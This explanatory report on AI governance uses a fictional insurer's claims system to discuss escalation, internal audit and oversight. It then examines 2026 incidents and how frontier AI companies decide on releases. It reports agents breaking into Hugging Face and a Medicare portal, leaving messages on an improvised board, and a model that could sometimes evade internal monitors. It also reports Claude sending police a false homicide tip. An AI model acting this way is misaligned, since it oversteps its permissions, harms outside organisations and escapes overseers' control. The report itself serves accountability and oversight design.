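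The same approach can't replace the check on each refusal, because every wrong one harms a patient and the board has required a person's confirmation. But the insurer could make that check more realistic by limiting the number of refusals. Four reviewers with 20 minutes per claim can properly read 1,440 a month, so the insurer could automatically pay small disputed claims until the system recommended no more refusals than that. It would pay some invalid claims, but the finance director could estimate that cost and compare it with the salaries of eight more reviewers.

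## How problems are escalated and internally audited

The insurer's case reviewers can't suspend the claims system, so they have to escalate serious problems, which means passing them to someone with the power to deal with them. Escalation works only if several people each do a small job on time, and internal auditors check whether they did.

### What should follow a warning

The table uses invented details to show how the insurer could handle another fault like the one in February, when 310 urgent claims went to the ordinary queue.

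| Step | What should happen | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An alert tells staff that the urgent queue is unusually short, or a reviewer reports an urgent claim in the wrong queue. | Staff take a short queue as good news. |
| Classification | The risk analyst on duty rates the fault as serious, because patients may be waiting for treatment. | The analyst treats it as a minor IT fault, because no money is missing. |
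| Deadline | The owner must hear within an hour and decide within four. | The procedure asks for a report "as soon as possible". |
| Recipient | Helen Marsh, or Tom Ashby when she is away. The chief risk officer gets a copy. | The warning goes to a shared mailbox that nobody reads at weekends. |
| Decision | Marsh has staff sort urgent claims by hand, and records her reasons. | She asks for more analysis and leaves the system running. |
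| Notice | Staff phone the patients that day, starting with those who need treatment soonest. | The insurer waits until it has finished investigating. |

The deadlines should run from the moment anyone notices the fault. If they started only once the fault was classified, an analyst could take a week to rate it without missing a deadline. Some laws also set deadlines for telling a regulator, but a patient waiting for an operation may need help sooner.

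The insurer also needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. If Marsh and Ashby are both on a plane, the system will keep misplacing urgent claims even though nobody has decided to leave it running. After four hours without an answer, the analyst on duty should be able to start manual sorting without permission.

Staff can truthfully tell a patient on the first day that her claim may be late and that someone is checking it, even if managers want to wait because the early facts could be wrong.

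### Alerts that come too often or too late

Suppose 70 urgent claims normally arrive each day, and the February update diverted half of them. Without the diversion, the daily number would usually fall between about 53 and 87 if it varied only by chance. The insurer could set its alert at different levels.

| Drop that sets off the alert | False alarms a year | Would it have caught the February fault? |
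|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 125 | Yes, if staff were still reading the alerts |
| 25% | About 6 | Yes, almost certainly on the first day |
| 80% | Practically none | No |

Staff who get a false alarm every three days will soon ignore the alerts, so the most sensitive setting could work as badly as the least sensitive one. Real claims also vary with weekends and holidays, so the insurer should compare each Monday with other Mondays.

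The same problem affects warnings from people. If Marsh had to hear about every recommendation reviewers rejected, she would get about 200 reports a month. But if only faults that cost the insurer money counted as serious, nobody would have had to tell her about the 310 urgent claims.

Several small warnings can also together indicate a serious problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that about two months earlier, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for each other on an improvised message board. It adds that responders traced a monitoring tool's alert on 27 June to the same message board, and that the on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation the agents were taking part in.

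OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. On-call staff have to judge quickly, and a single odd message may not justify stopping expensive work. A rule that a second related warning automatically goes to someone more senior would have left less to their judgement.

### A route around the manager

Marsh has a reason to play down the system's errors. Even if she welcomed bad news, her reviewers might not risk annoying the person who writes their appraisals. They need a way to report a problem to someone other than her.

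EconoTimes' *Ibeji Says AI Governance Depends on How Boards Handle Pressure* (2026) summarises a column by Amaka Ibeji, who founded a digital assurance company. She lists pressures that can affect decisions about AI, including money already spent and an executive's public support. She wants directors to ask whether employees can speak up safely and whether their concerns reach someone with the authority to respond. Her column contains no data on how often warnings get lost, but asking these questions takes little effort.

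At the insurer, a reviewer could normally tell Marsh first, which would give her a chance to fix the problem. If Marsh didn't reply within two working days, or if the complaint was about her, the reviewer would go to the head of internal audit, who would log the report and tell the audit committee what happened to it. Whistleblower laws protect some employees who tell someone outside the company.

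Some staff will use this route for personal grievances, and managers may feel that their staff are bypassing them. With four reviewers, the extra work would be small. A year without reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusted the route.

### The three lines at the insurer

Reviewers' reports go to internal audit because its head doesn't work for the managers it checks. The table shows how the three lines divide the work on the claims system.

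| Line | Who | What they do | Whom they report to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Marsh, the case reviewers and the IT staff who install updates | Run the system, check its output, and log and fix faults | The chief executive, through Marsh and the head of IT |
| Second | The chief risk officer and the compliance staff | Define what counts as serious, challenge Marsh's figures, and suspend refusals if necessary | The chief executive, with direct access to the risk committee |
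| Third | The internal auditors | Test whether Marsh and the chief risk officer did what they were supposed to do | The audit committee |

If internal auditors could suspend the system, they would share responsibility for running it and would have to audit their own decisions. They usually depend on the chief executive for office space and payroll, but the audit committee should decide their budget and approve the appointment or dismissal of their head.

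An audit of the claims system could include these tests:

- To check that the ownership register is complete, auditors compare it with the insurer's payments to software vendors.
- To check that Marsh can stop the system, they watch her suspend its refusals and time how long it takes.
- To check that warnings arrive, they follow 30 logged incidents from the first report to the final decision.
- To find incidents that nobody logged, they start with 30 patients' complaints and look for each one in the incident log.
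- To check that managers kept their promises, they return to the problems in the last audit report.

The complaints are especially useful, because an auditor who looks only at the log will never find a warning that somebody failed to enter.

The insurer's internal auditors recheck 200 refusals every quarter, and Marsh and the board both rely on the result. This arrangement is questionable because the recheck has become part of how the insurer runs the system, and nobody independent checks whether the auditors judged the refusals correctly. The chief risk officer's staff could do the quarterly recheck instead, and the auditors could then recheck 40 of the 200.

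Auditors who test each system separately can also miss harm that several systems cause together. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) gives an example from lending. Two groups of applicants are equally likely to repay, but the lender has less information about one of them. Each of the lender's AI components lowers an applicant's score when there is little information about them. A local check confirms that applicants with the same adjusted score get the same decision.

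Suppose two applicants both deserve a score of 700. The components subtract 10 points from the applicant with a long credit history and 40 from the one with a short history, and approve anyone above 680. The lender therefore approves the first applicant at 690 and refuses the second at 660. Every component passes its check on every decision, but the lender turns away more people from one group. An auditor would find this only by comparing the groups' approval rates across the whole lender.

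De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also warn of outcomes that no single owner can explain. At the insurer, the tool that sorts post might delay a hospital's letter by a week, and the claims system might then refuse the claim because the letter was missing. Marsh doesn't own the post tool, and its owner doesn't see refusals. The three researchers, who work at the bank Santander's AI lab, give an example that proves this kind of failure is possible. They also ran two simulations, but haven't tested their proposed controls in a working bank.

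### Internal audit at AI developers

Banks and insurers have had internal auditors for decades. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, argued in 2023 that developers of the most advanced AI need them too. Internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and offer staff somewhere to take concerns. He acknowledged that they would slow the company down, that they could end up serving senior managers' interests, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice.

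A recent search at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggests that outside evaluators may help a company find incidents its own checks miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had entered real computer systems during security tests. Staff scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which they thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The scan missed another set of transcripts with internet access. Staff discovered these in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group, and found a fourth incident in them, dating from January.

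Financial auditors routinely check whether a list is complete before they test the items on it, and that check would have been useful here. But work done for an outside reviewer exposed the gap, so the episode supports external review at least as much as internal audit.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but staff already knew what those four looked like, so the search might still miss unfamiliar kinds of incidents. An internal auditor could test this by planting made-up incidents of such kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the search found. Checking a random sample would be much less useful, because even thousands of transcripts would probably contain none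 of the serious cases.

Few people understand both auditing and how developers train AI models, and those who do can probably earn more building the models. A developer could lend its auditors some researchers, but those researchers might be checking their friends' work, or their own. Management could also give the auditors too little money or computing power without ever openly refusing a request. The audit committee can prevent this only if its members know how much of each a proper audit needs.

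Internal auditors also have no general duty to publish what they find. Confidentiality may encourage staff to be frank with them, but the public then can't tell whether a developer's auditors found nothing, found a problem that managers fixed, or found one that managers ignored.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was automated but did not use machine learning. From 2015 the government compared people's benefit records with annual income figures from the tax office. If someone didn't supply payslips, the scheme divided their annual income by 26 and used the result as their earnings for every fortnight.

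This produced false debts for people with irregular work. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while she was unemployed, and demand that she repay some of her benefits.

A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 on who had known that this was unlawful:

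- In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 left out the problem.
- In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, who worked on the scheme, wrote to the head of the department that ran it, Kathryn Campbell, about the harm it was doing.
- From March 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled in several cases that such debts had no legal basis. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme.
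- In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that the averaging was unlawful. The department never had the firm finalise it.
- In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that it was unlawful. The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone that November.

In May 2020 the government announced refunds of A$721 million for about 470,000 debts. Some officials and ministers didn't see every warning, but for nearly five years, people with the power to seek a firm legal answer had reason to do so.

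Taylor bypassed her managers, as an escalation route should allow, but she emailed the head of the department running the scheme. Such a route has to end with someone who has no stake in the project. This is difficult in an Australian government department, where no board sits above the department head and the audit committee advises that same person. The Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017, but the commission found that the two departments had misled him.

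### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Services Australia, which had run Robodebt under an earlier name, ran the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline, based largely on emails and text messages released to parliament.

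| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident after searching old training and evaluation runs. |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emailed an inbox where the public can report security problems to Services Australia. |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff saw the email during a daily check. |
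| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability. |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident. |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public a few days later. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), his deputy, Richard Marles, said the impact was relatively minor because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics, but called the delay in reporting the breach "utterly unacceptable".

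OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice that its agent had got into a Medicare portal, and at least 29 more to tell the agency. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on news reports and OpenAI's statement, explains that the company wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account. Waiting had some merit because an early report can be wrong, but the agency couldn't fix the weakness until it knew about it, and someone with worse intentions could have used it. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

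The choice of recipient caused less delay than the wait, but it was easier to avoid. OpenAI could have phoned the agency's security staff instead of emailing an inbox that they checked once a day. Services Australia was also slow to follow up. The email offered a briefing and evidence, but according to Bot Mutiny, the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September.

The prime minister's department later reviewed the response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures, which were designed and tested for malicious attacks, were not suited to recognising a new kind of incident. Technical staff could confirm a flaw in a website, but officials were unsure whether the incident was novel, so they did not consider its wider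 implications early on.

ANAO, Australia's national audit office, examined how Services Australia managed cyber security incidents in 2024, and the agency agreed to ten recommendations. An auditor could easily test the public inbox by sending a realistic warning late on a Friday and checking when it reached someone senior.

### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, as Anthropic had instructed. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the page's form and indicated that it might know something about a case.

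Anthropic discovered the false tip more than two months later, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, CBS News reports in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Officers then found the tip in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026).

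Anthropic therefore knew about the tip for at most 19 of the 81 days between the tip and the notice. Two days after telling the police, the company described its wider findings in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and said it had notified each US government agency involved. The impact in Philadelphia was minimal partly by luck. If the tip had reached a detective, she could have spent weeks on a false lead, or called a victim's family, before anyone at Anthropic knew that Claude had sent it.

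### Failures to detect, pass on and act

The three cases went wrong at different points, so the same remedy would not have worked for all of them.

| | Robodebt | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem began | 2015 | 19 June 2026 | 18 July 2026 |
| Someone inside knew | Late 2014 | By 12 August | After mid-September |
| Main response | Averaging stopped in November 2019 | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September | Anthropic told the police on 7 October |
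| From knowledge to response | Nearly five years | At least 29 days | At most 19 days |
| Main failure | To act | To detect, then to pass on | To detect |

Better monitoring would have helped most in Philadelphia, because nobody at Anthropic had seen the tip and so nobody could report it. An automatic check on every form that Claude submitted during the task could have revealed the tip the same day, and an enforcement point could have held the form until a person had read it. These controls belong to the first line, and internal auditors can test them by having a model submit a harmless form to a site the company owns.

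OpenAI's security staff also needed better monitoring, but for the last 29 days the failure was that they did not pass on what they knew. A deadline for preliminary notice and a list of emergency contacts would have prevented most of that failure. The second line should write both, because the team whose agent caused the incident has the most reason to keep investigating before it tells anyone. The prime minister's department recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, but this did not itself create a duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

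Monitoring would have helped little with Robodebt, because lawyers had identified the central problem before the scheme began. A rule against raising debts while their legality was in serious doubt would have required those who wanted to continue to show that the debts were lawful. An accountable owner would then have had to sign a statement to that effect, with the lawyers' 2014 advice attached. Internal auditors could have reported a missing signature, but they couldn't have stopped the debts. The government stopped averaging incomes only when it was about to lose a Federal Court case brought by a woman with one of these debts, who was represented by legal aid lawyers.

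## Who can stop a release at a frontier AI company

If the fictional insurer's claims system fails, Helen Marsh can suspend its refusals and have staff reassess them. A frontier AI company, which develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, has fewer ways to correct a mistake. If a new model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the company can withdraw the model but can't undo the attack. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, other people can keep running their copies.

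Someone therefore needs the power to stop a release before it happens. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built unusual structures for this, which differ in how directly people outside management can use that power.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, describes how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Staff test each major model for its ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and improving AI. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it has "High" capability, which means it significantly increases an existing danger. Safeguards are also required during development if the model has "Critical" capability, which means it could create a new kind of danger.

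At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting it, so the group can't "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it.

This makes it clear who answers for a release, but Altman also has to raise money and keep up with competitors. The insurer's chief risk officer can suspend refusals even if Marsh objects, whereas OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations. Altman couldn't easily overrule it in secret, though, because OpenAI promises to document the group's recommendations and employees can ask for a summary.

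The group also depends on the people who do the testing. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, is above the chief executive. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, its role was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns.

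In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of it but has the sole power to appoint its directors, and can also remove them. California's attorney general, who supervises charities, agreed not to object to the change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI agreed to, including these terms:

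- The committee belongs to the Foundation, and has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
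- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and see the information its directors receive.

The right to halt a model that has passed its tests is valuable because the people who wrote the tests may have overlooked a danger. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute about the agreement. KPBS (2025) reported that Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, saw a "pretty active role" for the committee.

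The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed models many other times. He said there had been no pushback. His testimony appears in a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that considers OpenAI's restructuring a major loss for the public. This is better evidence than most companies offer that directors ever stop anything, though the public doesn't know why the committee asked for the two delays or what OpenAI changed as a result.

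The coalition's main worry is that the committee consists of part-time directors, with no public sign that they have dedicated staff. But the memorandum requires the company to supply the staff the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The committee could therefore ask for its own testers, and the company would struggle to refuse.

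The bigger difficulty may be that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, says "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" (Stokel-Walker, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, 2026). Delaware's attorney general required at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's research on making AI follow human intentions. He joined the committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, which seems to meet the attorney general's condition. The appointment also gives Kolter a colleague who can judge technical evidence for himself.

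Halting a release cannot prevent harm that a model causes during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal evaluation, when there was no release to halt. The committee's right of approval covers safety and security more broadly, so the committee could perhaps have demanded tighter controls on testing. But OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security decision, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

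### How OpenAI delayed Astra

OpenAI's managers also slowed development of a forthcoming model, Astra, when they could not rule out in early August 2026 that it had Critical abilities in cyberattacks. Their framework required them to do so until they had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). They then paused their largest planned run of one kind of training and began to rewrite the framework, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes.

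OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after Axios reported the slowdown. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and described stricter isolation, wider monitoring and a check that could block internal use. The company acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to. OpenAI did not name the person who approved the release.

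On 28 September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont credits the researchers and does not mention the committee.

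Both delays set OpenAI back in a competitive market, and no regulator had publicly ordered either one. This suggests that written thresholds and worried researchers can influence a decision even when the chief executive has the final say. But the delays came soon after the Hugging Face breach, when another incident would have been especially embarrassing. OpenAI had also promised to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Not For Private Gain found that it hadn't, so staff had to improvise Astra's safeguards instead of applying a standard agreed beforehand.

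### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. The company says this legal form lets directors consider the public interest but makes them directly accountable only to shareholders. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the Trust, says the Trust would over time gain the power to elect a majority of the board.

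The Trust can now appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so they can decide who fills the other three seats. Outside investors cannot choose any director against the founders' wishes, even if they own a large part of Anthropic.

Suppose the three directors elected by the founders want to release a model, and the four chosen by the Trust think it is too dangerous. If the board decides by simple majority, the four can stop the release. If one of the four changes sides, the release goes ahead. The Trust could replace that director, but finding a successor might take months, and the company could release the model the next day.

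The four can vote on a release only if it reaches the board. Stokel-Walker found that Anthropic's prospectus, the document it published for investors, didn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who runs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, told him he didn't think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board. In 2025, Anthropic's separate safety policy gave such decisions to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". That partly answers the question, but a company can usually change a policy more easily than the rules for electing its directors.

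| Role in a release | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff who assess the model |
| Decides | The chief executive or someone he designates | The chief executive and responsible scaling officer, under the 2025 policy |
| Reviews | The Safety and Security Committee | The board, with advice from the Trust |
| Can reverse the decision | The committee or the board | The board, though the prospectus has no clear rule about releases |

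When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it described the Trust's role as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders. A trustee worried about a model could warn the chief executive, but would need other trustees' support to change the board. OpenAI's committee has more direct power over releases. Anthropic's arrangement has the advantage that the people who choose most of its directors have no shares to protect.

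Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the structure is "a gamble of sorts on the character of" the trustees. The founders helped choose the first trustees. This may have brought in people who believe in the company's mission, but it could also make the trustees slow to oppose the founders.

### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Most of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and other investors also pressed for his return. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

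The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run the company without its staff and money. They also gave the public little explanation, which probably made it harder for employees to take their side. Before using its strongest power, a board should consider whose cooperation it will need afterwards and what those people will need to hear.

An independent review later found that the board dismissed the chief executive because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about safety, according to Stokel-Walker. The crisis is therefore good evidence of how hard it is to remove a popular chief executive, but weaker evidence of what would happen if directors delayed a model and gave a safety reason.

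Kolter's two requests for delay are closer to that situation, and he reported no resistance. A delay of a few weeks harms employees and investors much less than losing their chief executive. If the committee halted a model for a year while a competitor released a similar one, it might face the same pressure as the 2023 board. The four directors chosen by Anthropic's Trust could face it too, because Anthropic's researchers can also find other jobs.

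Employees sometimes favor caution over speed. Researchers' concerns led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and a company that ignored such concerns could lose the people it needs to build its next model. Directors who want to stop a release will have a better chance if researchers can raise their concerns with them directly.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have no equivalent of Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's Foundation. Their 2025 safety frameworks placed release decisions with people inside the company:

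- Google DeepMind required an internal governance body to find that there was an adequate case for a model's safety before general release.
- Meta let a leadership team approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, planned to name a risk owner for each main danger, such as cyberattacks.

Naming risk owners is close to the insurer's approach if the owners can stop a release. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and holds most of the shareholder votes, so he could later vote out directors who blocked a model he wanted.

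### Scores for twelve written frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI compared what twelve developers had promised in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers gave reasons and suggested improvements.

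Overall scores were low, from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice in the group on every criterion would still have scored only 54%. Governance had the most room for improvement. The median was 20%, but a company that copied its competitors' best practices would have scored 75%. This is encouraging because companies can appoint an independent committee without any new scientific discovery.

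OpenAI scored 90% on board oversight and Anthropic 25%, while nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive responsible for risk. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were among the eight companies whose frameworks described no such role. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who could veto a decision. This makes it hard to catch a company breaking a promise, because one that wrote only that it "may consider" a pause can carry on and still have kept its word.

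The scores measure what companies write, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ. They also focused more on whether a commitment was present than on how good it was, and some scores depended on their own judgement. They based the criteria on a risk management proposal that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped write, so a company with a different but sensible approach might have lost points.

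OpenAI's 90% reflects a committee with impressive written powers, but investors can't tell from the score whether the committee has enough staff or heard about the problems before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's 25% may partly reflect where it describes its governance, because the Trust's main powers come from the company's corporate documents. The scores are most useful for finding gaps that regulators or investors can ask about, such as a framework that doesn't name anyone who can veto a release.

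### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

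The accord calls for four layers of controls but sets no dates for them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to some deadlines with a White House task force in early December. Stan lists SpaceX as the signatory in place of xAI.

| Layer | What it should do | What the companies agreed to do, and when |
|---|---|---|
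| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checks | Make sure that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Form a team to monitor model safety by 31 December |
| External checks | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an external auditor by 31 December |
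| Board oversight | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure that managers fix problems | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January |

The layers resemble the insurer's three lines, with an outside auditor and a board committee added. The design is reasonable, and the committee would hear from people other than the managers who want to release a model. But Mascellino mentions no power to halt a release. If an auditor found that a model's controls were failing, the committee would have to make sure somebody fixed them, but managers could argue for releasing the model in the meantime.

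Companies can also meet the timetable without changing much. A company can hire an auditor on 31 December, a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the companies promised only to "aim" for the committee meeting. The auditor's independence will depend partly on the contract, since the company it examines is also its client.

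The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that missed a deadline would face bad publicity and perhaps an uncomfortable meeting at the White House, but the administration that would impose these consequences has also said that AI companies should police themselves.

### Promises without penalties

David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, presented the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

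Speed is a strong argument for voluntary commitments. The companies set deadlines about two months after signing, and a law could have taken years. Their staff also know more than legislators about how a new model might fail, and can change a safeguard as soon as it stops working. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work OpenAI had already begun in November, in which outside groups such as METR examine its models and monitoring.

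Voluntary arrangements can also become binding later. OpenAI's committee started in 2024 as an advisory group that included the chief executive. Within 18 months, OpenAI had promised a state attorney general that the committee could halt releases and that its chair would stay off the company's board. Those terms would probably have been harder to negotiate if the committee hadn't already existed.

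The argument against relying on a company's promises is that it can change them when keeping them would hurt its business. Stelling and colleagues found revised frameworks that weakened commitments or made them vaguer without clear justification. Some companies also measure their risk against competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows it to lower the safeguards it requires if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to judge that this wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk and announce the change, and it would have to stay more protective than the competitor. But if several companies each aim to be slightly safer than the least careful one, they could all become less safe.

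Companies may also promise less once a promise becomes enforceable. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, while keeping its older framework for practices that go further. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework "watered-down" and notes that OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking it. The criticism has some force, because the new framework applies mainly to released models, whereas the Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing.

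The coalition overstates some of the differences between OpenAI's older and newer frameworks. It complains that OpenAI now only says it "may" consult outside experts, but the older framework promised outside testing only when OpenAI thought it necessary and feasible. The new framework also forbids a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and it refers readers to the older one for details on who decides. Under both frameworks, OpenAI judges what risk is acceptable.

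Binding rules can serve a company's interests too. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen an AI safety law that the company had lobbied against the year before, and an expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might hold back OpenAI's competitors. That is a reason to examine the details of the proposal. But smaller developers can also build dangerous models, and the accord covers only the six companies that signed it.

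OpenAI's agreement with California is a better model than the accord. OpenAI accepted both voluntarily, but the state's attorney general could go to court if the company took away its safety committee's power to halt releases. If one of the accord's six signatories disbanded its safety team, the others could complain but couldn't make it bring the team back.

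## What a management-system certificate shows

Companies that use AI can pay an outside firm to examine how they manage it and issue a certificate. The main international standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It covers a company's management system, meaning its documented policies, roles and procedures for AI.

The standard covers policy, roles and risk controls rather than a single tool, as Sartoretto (2025) explains in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, written for Canada's standards council. A customer who sees the certificate on a vendor's website could easily assume somebody has tested the product.

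### How the insurer would get a certificate

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, sets out the international rules that certification firms follow. If the fictional insurer applied for a certificate, the process would go like this:

1. The insurer chooses the scope. It includes the claims system and the tool that sorts post, but leaves out its third AI system.
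2. Helen Marsh and the chief risk officer assess the risks, including what a wrong refusal does to a patient.
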